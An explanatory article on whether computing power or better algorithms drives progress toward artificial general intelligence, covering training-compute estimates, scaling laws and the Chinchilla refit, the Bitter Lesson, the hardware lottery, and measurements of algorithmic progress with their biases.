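# Computing Power or Better Algorithms: The Debate over What Will Lead to Artificial General Intelligence

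## What do the two sides mean by compute and by algorithms?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Several large companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, are trying to build it, but researchers disagree about how to get there. Some mainly emphasize compute, the amount of calculation that goes into an AI system, and therefore the chips, data centres and electricity behind it. Others emphasize algorithms, the methods by which a system learns and works. Nearly all agree that both are necessary, because an algorithm needs a machine to run on and the machine does nothing useful without one. They disagree about which of the two is limiting progress, and this disagreement is hard to state precisely because both "compute" and "algorithms" can mean several different things.

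### How developers make a language model

Most of the debate concerns large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Those strengths are the model's parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. The network's architecture is what each layer computes and how the layers connect. Nearly all current language models use the transformer, an architecture introduced in 2017. Its distinctive part is "attention", a mechanism for weighing which parts of the input matter most in interpreting the rest.

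The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, divides the development of a model into stages. Developers start by gathering and cleaning data, much of it from the internet, which can take a lot of labour. In the next stage, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples. Pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for a particular task.

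Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. The report rates this stage as moderately compute-intensive and very labour-intensive. Developers train the model further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, often many times, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from people's preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check. Both producing the attempts and learning from them use compute.

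After release, a model also uses compute each time it performs a task, which researchers call test-time compute. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need more of it per question. Developers also use a large amount of research compute, which outsiders rarely see, to run constant experiments on which methods work. Most of these runs never become products. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, cites a 2025 estimate that 44% of OpenAI's computing went to serving users, which left only about half for training and experiments combined.

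### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as one multiplication. For a standard language model there is a handy rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) explains where the six comes from. To process one token, a transformer uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters requires a pass backward through the network, which takes about twice as many operations, adding four more. The rule leaves out some work that depends on the length of the text, but this work is a small share of the total in a large model. The rule also assumes a "dense" model, one that uses all its parameters on every token.

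The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, calculates that training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took about 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. That model is small by current standards. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. That threshold is about 1,300 times the Commission's figure.

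Answering questions needs only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter per token. A model has therefore used as much compute answering questions as it did in training once it has processed about three times as many tokens as it trained on. For the Commission's example that would be ten trillion tokens, a large but plausible amount for a product with many millions of users.

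One can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they actually reach. The Commission does this for an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 300 trillion operations a second. At half of peak speed, that comes to about 10²³ FLOP.

Either way, somebody has to decide which computing to include. For the most capable models, the Commission counts the generation of non-public synthetic training data, even the samples the developer threw away. It leaves out exploratory research that taught the staff a more efficient training method, and the training of a larger "teacher" model whose outputs a smaller model learned from. These rules may suit a regulator, but they can mislead in an argument about what drives progress, because the training compute of a finished model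 can omit much of the computing that made the model possible.

### Four inputs behind two words

"Compute or algorithms" suggests two inputs. There are at least four: hardware, algorithms, data and research labour.

Hardware growth comes from chips that do more calculation per dollar and from higher spending. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines the two in its forecasting tool, the *Direct Approach Interactive Model*. The result, called "physical FLOP", is the amount of calculation available in a given year before accounting for better algorithms.

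Algorithms include the architecture, the training procedure and reinforcement learning techniques. In practice, people use the word for nearly everything except hardware, which especially obscures the role of data. A developer who filters out junk text, or has an existing model write better practice problems, may get a more capable model from the same number of FLOP without changing the architecture. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes "algorithmic progress" as probably a bit of a misnomer and prefers "software progress" for better algorithms and better data combined.

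Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, is hard to assign to one category. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took only 3% as much compute to train. An analyst could reasonably attribute this result to a better algorithm, better data, or the compute used to train the teacher, and that choice moves credit from one side of the debate to the other.

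Research labour is the work of the people, and increasingly of the AI systems, that come up with improvements. Researchers need experiments and experiments need chips, so labour and hardware are not separate either. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put the link into two equations. Write C for training compute, E for experimental compute and A for a multiplier that stands for the quality of the algorithms. The ability of an AI agent, which they measure by the length of task it can complete half the time, depends on the product A × C. The multiplier itself grows according to

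dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, with β and λ both positive.

Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. The better the algorithms already are, the more slowly they improve in percentage terms, unless spending on experiments rises to compensate. Compute therefore enters this model twice, in training and in the search for better algorithms. This assumption comes from the economics of innovation, and people who expect a few clever researchers to find the next breakthrough on modest machines would reject it.

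### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Researchers need a common measure to compare a better method with a bigger computer. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses the compute-equivalent gain. Researchers first measure the performance of a model trained in the old way with compute C, then measure it again with the new method applied at the same C. They then estimate the compute C′ that the old method would have needed to reach the new score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, so if the old method would have needed five times the compute, the gain is 5.

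One of their cases is Toolformer, a model of 6.7 billion parameters that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was above 20. On question answering, where they compared Toolformer with another model, they estimated only that the gain exceeded 7. Teaching Toolformer to use its tools took about a thousandth of the compute used in its original training.

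A calculator with a compute-equivalent gain of 20 is less useful than a twentyfold larger training run, because it helps only with arithmetic, while more training compute tends to help with almost everything. The gain also depends on the test and the family of models used to measure it, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge, so the figure means little without a stated baseline.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a stated reference method. If a developer uses ten times as much compute as before and a method three times as efficient, effective compute rises thirtyfold. A rival still using the old method would need thirty times the original compute to keep up. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) apply the same multiplication to the whole field. They put annual growth at 1.5-fold for compute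 per dollar, 2.5-fold for spending on hardware and threefold for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold rise in effective compute each year, with considerable uncertainty about each factor.

Multiplying the two gains assumes that the new method helps equally at every size. Suppose instead that the method is worth a factor of 2 on the original computer and 3 on one ten times larger. The better method alone would give a gain of 2, more compute alone a gain of 10, and both together a gain of 30 rather than the expected 20. The extra factor of 1.5 comes from neither input alone. Researchers call such an improvement scale-dependent, and the credit for it can't be divided cleanly between compute and algorithms.

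### Where people stand

On one view, present methods will reach AGI if developers keep scaling them up, with bigger models, more data and more reinforcement learning. People who hold this view expect ordinary refinements to these methods but see no need for another discovery on the order of the transformer. They point to scaling laws, the regular relation between compute and performance, and to the "bitter lesson" that general methods that use a lot of computation have tended to beat hand-crafted ones. A remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, quoted in the blog post "AGI, ASI, A*I", leans this way. He said that anyone who eyeballs the rate of improvement might "think that we'll get there by 2026 or 2027".

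Others think scale is necessary but expect that one or two breakthroughs are still missing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is the best-known example. The same post quotes him as saying that half of the company's effort goes to scaling and half to innovation, and that AGI will probably need both. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an interview in which the missing pieces include hierarchical planning and long-term memory. This view can be close to the first. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that by May 2026 Hassabis thought AGI could arrive within four years, because he was increasingly confident that the industry was on the right technical path.

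Other researchers think present architectures, or the way developers train them, are the wrong route altogether. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." The complaint, roughly, is that people learn a great deal from little experience, and that predicting text will not produce this ability in a model of any size. This view is compatible with using large computers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who also doubts that more scale is enough, describes the present as an age of research again, "just with big computers".

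Many researchers are undecided. Genewein and colleagues, for example, call scaling the main driver of the last decade's progress but say it is unclear whether today's paradigm can reach AGI or be extended to do so.

### What the question leaves open

The last two statements are consistent because "which matters more?" combines three separate questions: what drove past progress, what limits progress now, and what AGI will require.

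Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* distinguishes a narrow and a broad version of the historical question. The narrow version asks whether improvements in language models' prediction error depended more on compute or on algorithms. The broad version is counterfactual and asks whether algorithms would have improved more slowly if nobody had built the data centres. Better algorithms could account for most of the improvement even if nobody would have developed them without the data centres.

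The question about the present is whether a laboratory would speed up more with twice the chips or with twice the staff. Either could be true, whatever drove progress in the past. Even if compute accounts for almost all past progress, AGI could still require an idea nobody has had yet. It is also possible that the necessary ideas already exist and the remaining work is to build enough computing capacity.

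What AGI requires also depends on how it is defined. Google (2025) defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues ask for at least median human performance over a very broad set of them. Hassabis wants consistent performance across domains, which a system can lack even if it outperforms experts in a dozen fields. The choice of definition changes forecasts by years. In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg gave even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028 and expected "full AGI" within a decade. Two people could accept both forecasts and agree on how current models work, yet disagree about whether scaling will soon produce AGI, because one means minimal AGI and the other means full AGI.

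## Why do many researchers hold that computing power decides?

The most frequently cited argument for compute is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the end, by a wide margin. He calls the lesson bitter because the researchers who lost out had put a great deal of careful thought into their programs.

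In "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton argues that computation keeps getting cheaper, so far more of it becomes available within a period only slightly longer than a typical research project. Researchers tend to plan as if the amount were fixed. On a fixed computer, one of the few ways to improve a program is to add what people know about the problem, so researchers do that. It helps at first, but he argues that progress then levels off, and eventually somebody with a simpler method and a much bigger computer overtakes them.

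Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" begins its examples with chess. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, running on special hardware. Most computer chess researchers had been working on methods that drew on human understanding of the game, and they objected that people did not play by brute force. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later, after researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search. The winning Go programs also played against themselves to learn how promising a position was. In speech recognition, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in the 1970s. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and they lost to statistical models that used less of this knowledge and more computation. Computer vision researchers similarly gave up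 hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes in favour of neural networks.

The essay doesn't claim that bigger models are better, though people now often cite it that way. It also contains no figures or forecast of AGI. Sutton credits two methods, search and learning, and both are algorithms. People had to invent self-play and the statistical speech models, and the vision networks he praises still have some human design built in, notably convolution, which applies the same small filter across a whole image. He advises researchers to use methods that can discover things about space, objects or other minds instead of building in what people have concluded about them. An algorithms researcher can therefore cite the essay too, as advice to work on methods that will keep improving as computers do. Sutton has since become a critic of language models.

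Unlike the essay, scaling laws also let a company predict, up to a point, how much better its next model will be if it buys ten times as many chips.

### How scaling laws work

A scaling law predicts a model's loss. The loss on a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and researchers report the average over a large body of text. An average loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5%.

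For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Jared Kaplan and others, mostly at OpenAI, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss fell as a power law with parameters, data and compute. Each doubling of the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, or 2^−0.076, as long as data and compute were plentiful. The exponent was −0.095 for data and −0.050 for compute. The power law for compute held over roughly a hundred-million-fold range.

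Changing a transformer's proportions hardly affected its performance. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. If reshaping the network did so little and enlarging it helped every time, chips looked like the safer investment. But this result doesn't cover changes to the architecture itself. The LSTM, an older architecture, kept up with the transformer on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

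The paper also recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers accordingly built very large models and trained many of them on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of size. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) drew on more than 400 training runs and recommended instead that model size and data grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. The researchers tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same compute as for the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above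 Gopher.

Part of the disagreement came from a training setting. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to a model as training goes on. The earlier team had used the same schedule for shrinking them in every run, however much data the run was meant to cover, which distorted the comparison between more and less data. The episode supports a complaint in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a note by someone who trains models, that people now treat scaling as almost trivial.

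Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from using a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from training on finite data. More compute can shrink the last two terms, which together make up the reducible loss, but it can't reduce E.

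The first published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original constants implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20. The stated margins of error were also so narrow that achieving them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The original team's fitting program had stopped before it found the best answer, and rounding in the paper made the fit worse.

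| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The corrected constants give about 20 tokens per parameter, so the practical advice is unchanged. Researchers are still improving the formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines the 2020 and 2022 versions, and on one set of training runs it cut the error in predicting larger models to about a third.

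### What ten times the compute buys

Putting Chinchilla's size and data into the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.974 (1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075), of which only 0.157 is reducible. With ten times the compute, divided equally between size and data, the reducible part falls to 0.104 and the total to 1.921. The probability the model typically assigns to the right token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%, which is a rather small gain for ten times the compute, at least on this measure.

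There is a shortcut for this calculation. If the developer always divides the budget in the best way, the reducible loss falls in proportion to C^−γ, where C is training compute and γ = αβ/(α+β). The original constants give γ ≈ 0.15 and the corrected ones 0.178. Other researchers have found lower values. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured 0.093 in their own small runs, close to the 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues had found in 2024. They note that the 2022 work used different text and a different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The differences look minor but have large consequences:

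| Exponent γ | Reducible loss removed by 10× compute | Compute needed to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.178 | 34% | 49× |
| 0.154 | 30% | 90× |
| 0.09 | 19% | 2,200× |

People on both sides of the debate use this curve. Those who favour compute point to its regularity, which allows a kind of forecast that proposals for new architectures don't come with. A leading developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once, but it can use the curve to estimate the result beforehand from models trained with far less compute. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), a dialogue between an imaginary believer and an imaginary sceptic, cites OpenAI's report that it predicted aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

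Those who favour algorithms point to the same curve's diminishing returns. At an exponent of 0.154, the first tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the reducible loss. The second removes 30% of what remains, or 21% of the original, and requires ten times as much added compute as the first. The third removes about 15% of the original and requires a hundred times as much as the first. Returns look even smaller under the 2020 law, which has no separate term for unpredictable text. At its exponent of 0.050, halving the total loss would take about a million times the compute. A better algorithm that achieved the same improvement on existing computers would save a great deal of hardware.

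Both readings are correct. The curve shows what happens when a developer scales up one training recipe and changes nothing else. It doesn't show how hard it would be to find a better recipe or what a small reduction in loss is worth.

### Does lower loss bring new abilities?

Lower loss is not a goal in itself. Loss is an average over every token, most of them routine, so the one symbol that decides whether a proof is valid counts no more than a comma. It also depends on the text and the tokenizer, so companies' results are hard to compare. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan's team left open whether lower loss would mean better performance on useful tasks, and suggested that a smooth loss curve might hide abrupt changes in ability.

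Once a model has learned easy regularities such as spelling and grammar, it can only predict text better by learning something about the subject. Patel's believer argues that to predict the next passage of a new short story, a model has to understand the characters' psychology. The sceptic replies that a compressed record of human knowledge is not the same as the ability to produce it. This is a fair objection to calling the model intelligent, but a weaker objection to expecting it to be useful.

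The record since 2020 mostly supports the view that computing power decides. GPT-3 was more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the writer known as Gwern, many people expected the benefits of scaling to tail off at that size, but they did not. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, which treats diminishing returns from scaling as a serious concern, also says that GPT-3 improved on more than a technical measure. GPT-3 wrote better text than GPT-2 and seemed to grasp concepts that the smaller model had not.

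Researchers have found it much harder to predict which abilities will appear at what size. This is partly because mistakes compound over a long task. If a job takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the job 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish it 82% of the time. Steady improvement on each step would therefore look like the sudden arrival of an ability. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate a weak claim, that error falls as a power law with compute, from a strong claim, that new cognitive abilities emerge as error falls. They think experiments could refute the weak claim but not the strong one, because the strong one doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when. This makes it hard to use the power law to predict when AGI will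 arrive, since AGI is defined by abilities rather than error.

But an ability may still emerge even if nobody can predict when. In 2023, Patel's sceptic cited GPT-4's 1.7% success rate on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, as a sign that language models were bad at long tasks. Leading models now often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Lower pretraining loss doesn't fully explain this improvement, because developers have also added reinforcement learning and long reasoning since then.

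Sceptics continue to argue that more compute now brings little improvement. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, writes that compute grows 10 to 100 times "while accuracy barely moves". Accuracy is a poor guide here because it can't exceed 100%, and how quickly it approaches that limit depends on the questions. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that the mix of easy and hard questions affects the shape of a benchmark's curve, and that designers rarely choose the mix deliberately. Once a model has answered everything except a few very hard questions, its score will rise slowly even if the model is still improving.

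### Chosen examples and lucky hardware

Sutton picked his four cases after the winners were known, and all of them are successes, so they can't show how often general methods fail. Chess and Go also suit his argument unusually well because they have exact rules and a clear result, which lets a program generate as much practice as it needs.

A later review of 20 years of papers from CVPR, a major computer vision conference, found that the field had adhered strongly to the essay's principles, according to the Wikipedia article *Bitter lesson*. This is stronger evidence than four anecdotes, but conference papers show only what researchers adopted, not how a neglected approach would have performed with the same money and machines.

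In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. The neglected approach may therefore never have had a chance. Her main example is neural networks. By the end of the 1980s researchers had most of the necessary algorithms, including backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each parameter, but the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as a promising direction. Ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications that these networks need, because data had to pass through a narrow channel between processor and memory. Graphics chips, developed for video games and films, happened to be good at them. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network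 that recognised cats, and a year later another team solved the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

This seems to support the case for compute, since the ideas existed before the machines did, but it also means that an idea can lose for reasons unrelated to its merit. Hooker suggests that capsule networks may be a current example. This design for image recognition was supposed to cope better with rotated objects and with the arrangement of an object's parts. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips. When she wrote, developing a new chip took two to three years and typically cost $30 million to $80 million, so hardly anybody would build one for an unproven idea. Whether a method "scales with computation" therefore depends on which chips the industry sells.

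Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a given idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The objection is a good reason to doubt that the transformer is the best possible architecture, but a much weaker reason to doubt that more compute improves transformers. A company planning next year's model also has to use existing chips.

### The price of the next gain

Even a reliable scaling curve is little use to a developer who can't afford to train the next larger model. Harvard DBMI's *The case for maximizing AI models’ efficiency—not size* reports that Hooker compared the pursuit of ever larger models to "building a ladder to the moon". In 2022 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued that growth in training compute would soon slow because training was expensive, chips were scarce and coordinating so many processors was difficult.

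However, early forecasts of a limit to scaling have not held up well. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* found that its own formulas contradicted each other at around 10¹² parameters and 9 × 10²³ FLOP. It conjectured that transformers might reach their best performance near that point, but warned that the figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. The contradiction arose because its training recipe added data so slowly as compute grew. Chinchilla used about two-thirds of that compute with a different recipe, and developers have since trained models with more than ten times as much. This doesn't settle whether further scaling can be funded, but it suggests caution about declaring that scaling has reached its limit.

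Hooker has more recently argued, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), that size has become a bad guide to quality. She points out that Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and that Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, she found more and more large models scoring below the best small one. She also thinks companies have a bureaucratic reason to prefer scale, because a bigger model fits into quarterly planning and is less risky to propose than an untried technique.

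These comparisons show less about compute than they seem to. Training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters, and Chinchilla had already beaten a model four times its size on equal compute. The small models are also mostly newer, with better data and training methods. Their results show that those improvements helped, but not that compute had stopped helping. To show that, one would have to scale up the improved models and find no gain. Patel's believer also has trouble separating the effects of compute and algorithms. When presented with an estimate that Google's Gemini Ultra used almost five times GPT-4's compute for nearly equal scores, he replies that Google hadn't caught up with OpenAI's algorithms. That may save the scaling law, but he thereby concedes that better algorithms can make up for a fivefold difference in compute.

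Hooker's position is more moderate than the slogan that scaling is over. She calls size the most dependable tool for new gains and expects systems to keep growing in the short term. Her central claim is that better architectures and training methods "define the rate of return for a given unit of compute". A believer in scaling could accept that claim. The remaining disagreement is whether finding the next improvement in the rate of return will cost less than buying the next tenfold increase in compute.

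In her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, as summarised by the training site DAIR.AI Academy, Hooker credits much recent progress to techniques that need little extra training compute, such as distillation and step-by-step reasoning. She adds that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, and that the results for performance on actual tasks are "murky or inconsistent" (quoted in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*). She expects future gains to come from better synthetic data, better ways for people to work with AI, and more test-time compute.

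The last of these fits her title poorly, because it also takes chips. When OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, it published a chart (reproduced by Forethought) showing that accuracy on a mathematics exam rose smoothly with both training compute and test-time compute. A model that tries several lines of reasoning before it answers is doing something close to search, one of the two methods that Sutton recommended in 2019.

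## How much of past progress came from better algorithms?

Researchers look to past progress for evidence on whether better algorithms or more computing power improves AI more. Outsiders can estimate how much compute a model took to train, but nobody can directly measure the contribution of better algorithms, so researchers infer it. They compare models from different years, estimate how much of the improvement came from more training compute, and attribute the rest to better algorithms.

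Economists measure productivity in much the same way, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out. To find technology's contribution to economic growth, they subtract the contributions of additional machines and workers and attribute the remainder, known as the Solow residual, to productivity. The simplest AI version is C = A × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms, and T is training compute. Capability is measured on a scale that would rise in proportion to compute if algorithms did not change. Suppose a new model is as good as the old one would have been with 100 times the compute, but its developer used only 20 times as much. The analyst then attributes the remaining factor of five to algorithms.

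A residual can mislead because it contains everything the analyst didn't measure. In AI, that includes cleaner data, more careful tuning of the training settings, training aimed at particular benchmarks, and help from a larger teacher model whose compute nobody counted. It also includes error. If an outsider guesses that a model took half as much compute as it did, the model looks twice as efficient as it is.

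Estimates of algorithmic progress, on the other hand, miss some real ingenuity. Chips become harder to keep busy as they get faster and more of them run together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that a company that only just manages to reach the same share of its chips' peak speed as last year will seem to have made no algorithmic progress. It trains bigger models, but all the improvement will look like growth in compute.

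### Reaching an old target with less compute

In an early study from 2013, Grace estimated how much a doubling of hardware had improved play in chess and Go, and credited the remaining improvement to software. Across these games and several other fields, gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Grace thought this was probably optimistic, since people tend to study problems where progress is fast and easy to measure.

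In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) tracked how much compute successive designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test images. Hernandez and Brown trained newer networks from public code, stopped each one when it matched that score, and counted the operations. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. The most efficient network needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as much arithmetic per pass. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement, would have made the hardware about 11 times more efficient.

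Even this fairly direct measurement depends on small choices. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold gain. The choice of target matters more. An easy target makes algorithms look unimportant because an old design can reach it with a little more compute, while a hard target may be almost impossible for the old design to reach with any amount of compute. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that the choice of target could change the estimated pace of progress by about a factor of ten.

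Hernandez and Brown also multiplied the gain from algorithms by the growth in compute used for the largest AI training runs. Between 2012 and 2018 that compute grew 300,000-fold, and they estimated that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold, so algorithms contributed a factor of only 25. This result heavily favours compute, but it combines the largest experiments in all of AI with efficiency gains on one modest image-recognition task.

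Cunningham and colleagues have made a similar measurement for language models. They report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, and the methods that match it quickly may not make leading models faster to train.

### Letting the date stand in for algorithms

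In 2022 Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to many image classifiers at once, so they didn't have to choose a performance target. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains that this method in effect averages over all possible targets, but needs a lot of data and assumes a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

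Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) brought the approach to language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which became the standard reference. They assembled 231 models from 2012 to 2023 for which they had the size, the amount of training data and the loss on standard collections of text. They then took the Chinchilla formula, left out the constant E because their data could not pin it down, and let both remaining terms shrink with time:

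L = (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y−Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y−Y₀))

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, Y is the publication date, and Y₀ is a reference year. The rates a and b measure how fast the two terms fall each year when model size and data stay the same, without describing any algorithm. Dividing b by β gives the growth rate of "effective data", which is how fast a developer would have to add data to get the same improvement with the old methods. Dividing a by α gives the corresponding rate for model size, and the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

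The team tried about 90 versions of the formula. Their preferred one implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This equals a 2.7-fold gain per year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. People usually quote it as threefold. In February 2026, Epoch AI published a calculation with updated data that widened the range to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

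Ho and colleagues calculated that improvements in algorithms between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as increasing compute about 22,000-fold. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms contributed 4.3 of the combined 10.3, or about 42%. But this estimate is sensitive to the assumed rate of progress, because small differences compound over nine years. The 22,000 figure comes from pooling the ten best versions of the formula. If the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved steadily every 8.4 months, the gain would be only about 7,400-fold. The team never saw a gain as large as 10,000-fold between any two models in their data. Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old and new designs on a small scale, measured a total gain of only about eightfold.

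Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values, a technique from game theory, to divide the improvement in prediction itself among model size, data and algorithms. The method turns an old model into a new one by adding the improvements in each in every possible order, then averages what each addition contributes. By this measure, larger models and more data accounted for 60% to 95% of the gains and algorithms for 5% to 40%. The share for algorithms was about 41% between a 2012 network and one from 2016, but only about 7% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3. The researchers found no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed, and they think spending on compute had outpaced it.

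### Why the fit could be wrong by a lot

The formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good algorithms on a given date, which is clearly false. Whitfill (2025) works out the consequences in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. If laboratories with better algorithms also train on more data than their rivals in the same year, the fit will attribute gains from algorithms to data. It will then overestimate β and so underestimate the rate of algorithmic progress, which is b divided by β. If laboratories with better algorithms instead use less data, perhaps because they can already win without it, the fit will overestimate the rate.

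Either pattern is plausible, but Whitfill has reason to suspect the second. In controlled experiments, where the algorithm stays the same, β is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04 from their collection of published models. If the experimental value is right and nothing else changes, Ho and colleagues overstated algorithmic progress about ninefold.

The correction divides the exponential growth rate by nine, rather than the yearly multiple, so a threefold gain each year would become a gain of about 13%. Whitfill calls it a first pass because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Whitfill also ran simulations with the dates and data sizes from the original study and a true growth rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when better algorithms tended to be used with more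 data, and 93% when they tended to be used with less.

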